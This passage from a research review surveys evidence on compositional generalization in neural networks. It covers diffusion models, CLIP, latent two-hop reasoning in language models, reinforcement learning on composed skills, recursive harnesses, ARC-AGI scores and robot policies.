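| Other architectures | a transformer was no better | a transformer needed fewer tasks |

Both teams find that standard networks can generalize once training includes enough distinct combinations. In both studies, generalization was also associated with representations from which a linear readout could recover the parts. Neither team claims that more examples of the same combinations would be enough. Redhardt and colleagues did not test this, because they drew fresh inputs throughout training, so examples were never scarce.

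The two studies still differ on how much variety is necessary. If the required number of combinations grows more slowly than the total, the required share falls as the grid gets larger, so the 75% from Uselis and colleagues could be specific to small grids. But their networks also had to find the factors in pixels, while Redhardt and colleagues' networks did not. That could also explain the difference, but neither study varies this while holding the rest constant.

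### Image generators

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) trained such models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations: one combination and the three that differ from it only in shape, only in color or only in size.

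The models learned the familiar combinations first. After about 20 passes through the data, they began to draw unseen combinations that differed from a training combination in one factor. After about 40, they suddenly learned to draw the remaining combination, which differed from every training combination in at least two factors.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden late improvement to how they scored the drawings. A drawing is right only if its shape, color and size are all right, so they multiplied the probabilities of getting each one right. If each probability is 0.5, the product is 0.125, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.73. When they averaged the probabilities instead, progress looked smooth. The models were therefore learning gradually, and color took them the longest.

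More recently, in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated variety from quantity much more cleanly. They trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colors, with the total fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures. For a given total, models trained on more combinations had fewer pictures of each. The number per combination ranged from 1,875 (8 combinations, 15,000 pictures) to about 208 (24 combinations, 5,000 pictures).

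Accuracy on unseen combinations rose consistently with the number of combinations in the training data. With 24 combinations and 10,000 pictures, every drawing of an unseen combination had the right shape and color. More pictures per combination brought no consistent gain. This is stronger evidence than the k = 1 experiment that quantity alone does not reliably help, because here each shape occurred with several colors, so the models could have learned to separate shape from color.

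Sethi and colleagues also varied the size of the grid, using four or eight shapes and 8 or 16 colors, with about 15,000 pictures each time. The number of colors that each shape occurred with in training, on average, largely determined the result:

| Colors per shape in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

This helps explain why adding values can be useful. Training on a quarter of the grid shows each shape in two colors when there are eight colors, but in four when there are 16. It also supports counting the colors seen with each shape rather than the share of the grid. With 16 colors, half the grid shows each shape in eight colors, which was more than enough.

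The same recipe did not work equally well for all pairs of factors. Each row below gives the accuracy of the factor in bold on unseen combinations, as training covered more of the grid:

| Factors | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| position and **size** | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| position and **shape** | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| color and **count** | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| shape and **size** | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
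| count and **shape** | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

In these experiments, the total number of pictures and the length of training grew along with the coverage, so the fixed-budget results better isolate the effect of variety. The failure on count and shape is partly a drawing problem, because most of the models' pictures contained objects that touched and merged, and the scoring program could no longer recognize the requested shapes.

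### Outside the training range

Filling the grid does not help with values beyond its edge. Sethi and colleagues trained separate models on single factors and asked for values outside the training range:

| Factor | Training range | Accuracy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 51.5% |
| position | central square of the picture | 29.7% |
| rotation | 45° to 315° | 68.0% |
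| count | 2 to 7 objects | 52.5% |

All the models were perfect on the values used in training. The size models also worked slightly beyond those values, drawing circles correctly up to a radius of about 24 pixels but failing at 27 and above. For rotation, the average doesn't show how much the runs differed. Four of ten models handled every missing angle well, while three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference for any of the four factors.

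In models trained on both size and position, accuracy on familiar sizes also fell from almost 100% at familiar positions to 8.9% at positions outside the training range. Unfamiliar sizes, by contrast, did not reduce accuracy on position. These models were small and their pictures simple, so the figures may not apply to commercial image generators. But none of the eight pretrained generators that Sethi and colleagues tried followed the requested size, and the best got the count right 58% of the time.

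### How often CLIP encountered the parts

Nobody chooses which combinations appear in web data, but researchers can search a model's training set afterwards. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* for CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They kept test items from two standard photograph collections if the objects in them had each appeared in a model's training data but never all together. The model then had to find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture.

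When CLIP searched for pictures, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When it searched for captions, it did slightly worse. In both cases, its success rose steadily with the geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies, which for two objects is

√(frequency of the first × frequency of the second).

If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as if each occurred 10,000 times, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The geometric mean thus gives a rare object much more influence, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are the bottleneck. They recommend balancing how often objects occur, which fits Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, where rarely used modules did harm.

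The test is fairly easy, however. To find a picture of a dog and a surfboard, a model only needs to detect both objects. It doesn't have to record which is on top of the other, so a model that ignores word order could do well. Wiedemer and colleagues themselves doubt that frequency would predict performance as well when a model must bind properties to several objects. When an item has three or more objects, some pairs of them may also have appeared together in training.

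Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, show that the pairing matters too. They measured how much more often two words occur together in LAION-400M captions than their separate frequencies would suggest:

ln(share of captions with both ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)).

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. Unlike a raw count of the pair, it does not fall merely because one of the words is rare.

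Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 pictures, each with a target object and a companion, and tested whether CLIP could name the target. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the least usual pairings than for the 5% with the most usual. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points for the smallest of four and 13.4 for the largest. When they pasted a small picture of another object into real photographs, the gap between usual and unusual companions was still 10 points, so the effect probably isn't only due to generated pictures of unusual pairs being worse.

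Further training on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP had adapted to one kind of unusual picture but had not become generally less dependent on familiar combinations.

These findings are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. The frequency of each object explains much of CLIP's performance on new combinations, but when objects are equally common, CLIP is still less accurate on unusual combinations. CLIP therefore learns to recognize an object only partly independently of the objects that usually surround it.

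### When a partial view of a style backfires

Analyses of web data can only find correlations, so Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained their own CLIP models on controlled data mixtures. They varied the object and the style of the picture, such as photograph, painting or sketch. They asked whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, would recognize a sketch of a dog.

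Each model trained mostly on photographs, which included all the objects. The table gives accuracy on sketches of objects that, except in the last row, it had never encountered as sketches:

| Sketches in training | Few other styles | Many other styles |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| of other objects that were possible answers in the test | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| of objects that were not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
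| of the tested objects too | not tested | 44.3% |

Variety in style helped in every row with a comparison, but adding sketches of some of the possible answers lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut in which a model trained only on sketches of those answers learns to favor them whenever it sees a sketch. To test this, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that could not be answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The replacements came from a different collection, so some of the gain could be due to the drawings themselves.

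Even with the most varied training, models generalized poorly to the very rough doodles of Quickdraw. A model trained on many styles recognized 50.7% of doodles when its training had included doodles of the same object, but only 1.7% when it had not. Training with captions that did not mention the style brought the model's final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, yet accuracy on objects it had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. In the intermediate layers, the model still used partly different neurons for doodles than for pictures of the same objects in other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the styles must share enough of the processing as well as the final representation, because otherwise what a model learns about dogs in photographs cannot help it recognize a dog in a doodle.

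## Do today's large models combine facts and skills learned separately?

A language model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model may have learned that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono, but it has to combine the two facts to answer.

The difficulty depends on whether the model may write out intermediate steps before answering. A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers. In a step-by-step answer, it can write "John Lennon" and then use the name as input for the next pass. In a direct answer, the first token must already be correct, so within a single pass earlier layers must identify the performer as Lennon and later layers must look up his spouse. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently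 Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call the unstated intermediate item, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for models' failure to answer questions that combine two facts even when they can answer a separate question about each fact. The gap is hard to measure because a model can sometimes answer correctly without combining the facts. Asked who married the singer of "Imagine", for example, it may answer Yoko Ono because it learned to link her to the song from texts that mention both, without using the fact that John Lennon sang it. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the item linking them was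 a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

Balesni and colleagues avoided such shortcuts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by teaching fictional facts to existing models, including GPT-4o. When the two facts needed for an answer came from separate documents, the models recalled each one perfectly and could combine them step by step, but did no better than chance when answering directly. They could answer directly when both facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt.

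### Why the second fact is out of reach

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in a small transformer with eight layers. They adapted a setup that Boshi Wang and colleagues had used in 2024 to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. They trained the transformer on 40,000 individual facts about 2,000 invented entities and on 273,600 questions that each combined two facts. These questions used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in training only by themselves, much as "jump" did in SCAN.

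| First fact | Second fact | Direct answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| practiced in two-fact questions | practiced in two-fact questions | all correct |
| learned only by itself | practiced in two-fact questions | improved late in training |
| practiced in two-fact questions | learned only by itself | near chance |
| learned only by itself | learned only by itself | near chance |

So the transformer could use an isolated fact as the first step of a two-fact question, but not as the second. The researchers attribute this to where in the network each lookup happens. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-fact question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. If that fact never occurred in a two-fact question during training, the upper layers were never trained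 to look it up.

Two interventions support this account. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially. They also built a looped version that runs the same four layers twice, so whatever the layers learn on the first round is available on the second. This raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. With real facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%. These were small networks with narrow training data, so the same cause may not explain every failure in a large model.

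### Direct answers in 2026

Models learn to combine facts slowly from general training on text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested them on about the simplest two-step question possible. The prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about when one of the new people was born. Even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

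Larger commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
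| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler adds no information, but it gives a model more positions at which to compute before answering. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its scores are also less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

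Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that much of the difficulty lies in retrieving facts from memory. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on questions requiring two or three lookups and was over 75% accurate on those requiring four.

Later in 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 newly written prompts. Four of them ask for the same chemical element. Its atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor gave his name to a capital city's airport. The questions differ only in how they identify the city:

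| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| by name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| as the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 540 answers from each model. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are rather obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The comparison is small and informal, and a model might answer some questions without working through every step. But the steady decline as the chain gets longer is what we would expect if Astra works through most of the steps.

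Subramani suspects that Astra's gain comes from looping, the same change that helped the small transformer, but this is unconfirmed. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumors, and Subramani says OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model rather than to recurrence.

Models therefore no longer fail across the board on direct two-fact questions, at least when they learned the facts from ordinary text. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right 128 times out of 128. However, neither Greenblatt nor Subramani used invented facts from separate documents, so their results do not show whether models still fail in the way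 Balesni and colleagues found.

### What writing out the steps changes

Once a model has written "John Lennon", it only has to recall a single fact, who Lennon's spouse was. The name is now an ordinary input that enters at the lowest layer, so the lower layers can look up the fact the way they learned to, and the upper layers don't need a copy of it. The model can then handle an unseen combination as two familiar problems in a row, much as Chang and colleagues' small transformers did.

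Reasoning within a single pass adds to what a model can do by writing out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two steps in a single pass could in principle reason twice as deep while writing the same amount.

Writing out intermediate steps helps only if a model can choose the right steps and use each result in the next one. A model that has learned every step separately may still be unable to do this.

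### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine its skills?

Critics of reinforcement learning say it only makes a model better at choosing among answers it could already produce, and Fu and Liu's results on SCAN fit that view. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can also teach a model something new.

The skills in this experiment were functions that edit strings, like those in PCFG SET. A model first learned single functions through next-token training, which teaches it to reproduce given text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that apply one function to the output of another. Afterwards, the model could solve problems that combined pairs of functions it had not practiced together, as well as chains of more than two functions, which were longer than any in its training.

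The controls make the result more convincing. Next-token training on the same composed problems did not produce these gains, so the data alone cannot explain them. In an earlier account, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task where the model had learned only the separate skills, which suggests that it had learned something general about using one result as the next input. Yuan and colleagues say the critics' conclusion holds only for tasks that a model can already solve fairly often given several attempts.

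Practicing skills separately is also not enough in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks improves the single skills more than training on single skills improves composed tasks.

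A little composed practice can go a long way. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, for models that trained on the original problems alone or also on chains of two:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Original problems | With chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
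| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion than Yuan and colleagues did. Its models had to solve several algebra problems in sequence and carry each result forward. Reinforcement learning on three to five parts greatly improved models whose supervised training had included two-part problems, but it didn't improve those trained only on single problems, even though they had all the separate skills.

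The results may conflict because the models started with different abilities. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Yuan and colleagues' training included chains of two functions, which a model might occasionally complete by luck. In the other work, every problem had at least three parts, so success may have been too rare to provide a signal. Neither work establishes this explanation, but if it is right, reinforcement learning can build on even a very weak ability to compose, but it needs some ability to start from.

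### Programs that divide the task

In all these experiments, the model has to keep track of the whole problem in one growing text. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that transformers remain unreliable at composing, and that a program around the model should do the composing instead. This program, called a harness, controls what the model receives in each call.

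Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the model, which sees only pieces of it. The model writes code that cuts the document up, sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model and combines the answers. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place, the code can divide the list into short batches, have a separate call label each batch, and add up the counts. A list eight times as long needs about eight times as many calls, but each call still receives a short batch of a familiar kind. Zhang and colleagues call this property "locally in-distribution".

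Researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a small open model from 2025, on short tasks and tested it on versions between 2 and 64 times as long. Without a harness, training often improved the model's scores on the short tasks more than on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, a harness that lets the model write code and call copies of itself, the two scores rose together. A simpler harness that let the model write code but not call copies of itself also handled longer inputs if code alone could solve the task, but it did worse when each piece required judgment, such as deciding what a question was about.

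The learned strategy also carried over between subjects. For example, after training to find texts with a similar writing style, the model got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks did not divide in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used eight harder benchmarks to test this, with a stronger model as well. The table gives average scores:

| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
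|---|---|---|
| no harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive Language Model, untrained | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| after reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| after reinforcement learning on tailored tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| after supervised training on tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness lowered the weaker model's average score, and training on short tasks only brought it back to its level without the harness. The harness helped the stronger model immediately, but training on short tasks added just 2.4 points and lowered three of the eight scores. The model must therefore already be able to find the right way to divide a problem, or learn it, because a harness does not supply it.

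The tailored tasks helped most, but Claude Opus 5.5 had already worked out how to divide the problems for the model. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude a separate sample of each benchmark and asked it to find a program that could solve the tasks. Claude then built artificial tasks with different content that the same program could solve. The 58.5 result shows that a model can apply a demonstrated strategy to new content, but it is weaker evidence that the model can devise a strategy for an unfamiliar problem.

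Another experiment gives the clearest support for the claim about transformers. The researchers took 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in random groups of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If the four successes were independent, the model should have finished about 90% of the groups, or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It finished 55.2% when it worked through all four in one text. After training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system, it finished 77.5%. When the prompt merely suggested doing this, it finished 47.2%. The 97.5% may be slightly too high because the researchers selected tasks that the model could solve, but that would hardly explain the drop to 55.2%.

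These results come from models well behind the frontier. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra for reference in the length experiments, but they ran it inside the harness, so the comparison does not show how well the model composes without it.

A harness could also carry over the wrong strategy. Hurley (2026) tested this in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, after Zhang published an earlier version of the argument as a blog post. One task was to count emails with a certain property, which can be done by adding the counts from each batch. The other was to count different senders. If Alice and Bob write in one batch and Alice, Bob and Carol in the next, adding gives five senders, but there are only three. Models made this mistake equally often with and without harness training. But the results leave the question open, because there were only 13 pairs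 of tasks and the effect on accuracy changed from −8 to −46 percentage points when Hurley reran them with a different random seed.

*Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that breaking a task into too many parts can lower the success rate, and that a harness that specifies only the first few steps can do better than one that specifies all of them.

When a harness does work, ordinary code combines the results in the same way whatever they are. This is close to the guarantee Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it comes from a symbolic program rather than the network.

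### What the ARC-AGI scores show

The strongest evidence against a general inability to compose is the rise in frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rules behind the change and apply them to a new grid, and the designers made many puzzles depend on several interacting rules. François Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in "ARC-AGI-2" (May 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

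That score is evidence against the claim that systems built on neural networks cannot find and combine several rules. But it measures a whole system, which includes the model, any reasoning it writes before answering, and the setup around it. The setup can affect the score substantially. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive environments, Mowshowitz's post reports that the same model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

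Outsiders cannot list the puzzles and combinations of rules in Astra's training data, so they cannot tell how many test puzzles were strictly unseen combinations. In a page introducing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who saw a step change in its ability to solve novel environments. But a new environment can still use familiar rules in familiar pairings. The score also doesn't measure how much the model can combine in a single pass. Subramani's direct questions are relevant here, and the earlier Astra still failed on longer chains.

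*Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people working on the subject. Respondents broadly agreed that the models of 2024 had not solved the problem, and they doubted that scale alone would. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores does not settle whether scale alone is enough, because it does not separate the effect of larger models from those of new training methods, longer written reasoning and better harnesses.

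### Robots with new pairs of skills

Large pretrained robot policies can still fail badly on a test as simple as the grid of shapes and colors. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each instruction was to pick up a cube in one of four colors and put it on a plate in one of four colors. The researchers demonstrated only the four combinations in which the cube and plate matched, 50 times each, and tested the models on the other 12.

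After standard training of all their weights, three models succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on demonstrated combinations but between 1.1% and 8.4% on new ones. With a third skill, pressing a colored button, success on new combinations was about 1% or lower. On a real robot, one of the models correctly picked up a blue cube but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

The demonstrations encourage this error because the color of the cube always predicts the color of the plate, so a policy can fit them perfectly while ignoring half of the instruction. The researchers call this a vision shortcut. They also tried training the models on each skill separately and running the skills in sequence, as a harness might, but success on new pairs of cube and plate rose only to between 13% and 26%. Dividing the task may have helped so little because the separate steps were still unfamiliar.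 No demonstration had shown a robot holding a blue cube while placing something on a green plate.

Their own method, CRAFT, keeps a camera image from a demonstration but changes the instruction to a new combination. Nobody has recorded the right movement for that pairing, so CRAFT uses one from a demonstration of the skill that the new instruction requires at that moment. It trains the model to represent this skill separately from the scene, so that combining the skill with that demonstration's scene produces the right movement. CRAFT doesn't copy the movement directly to the original image because the same skill, such as picking up a cube, takes different movements in different scenes.

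This raised success on new pairs to between 64% and 84%, and on new combinations of three skills to between 32% and 63%. On the real robot, successes on new pairs rose from 9 to 43 out of 60. The method requires demonstrations that include every skill. It also requires every task to follow the same order of operations, so it would not help a robot whose instructions also change the order.
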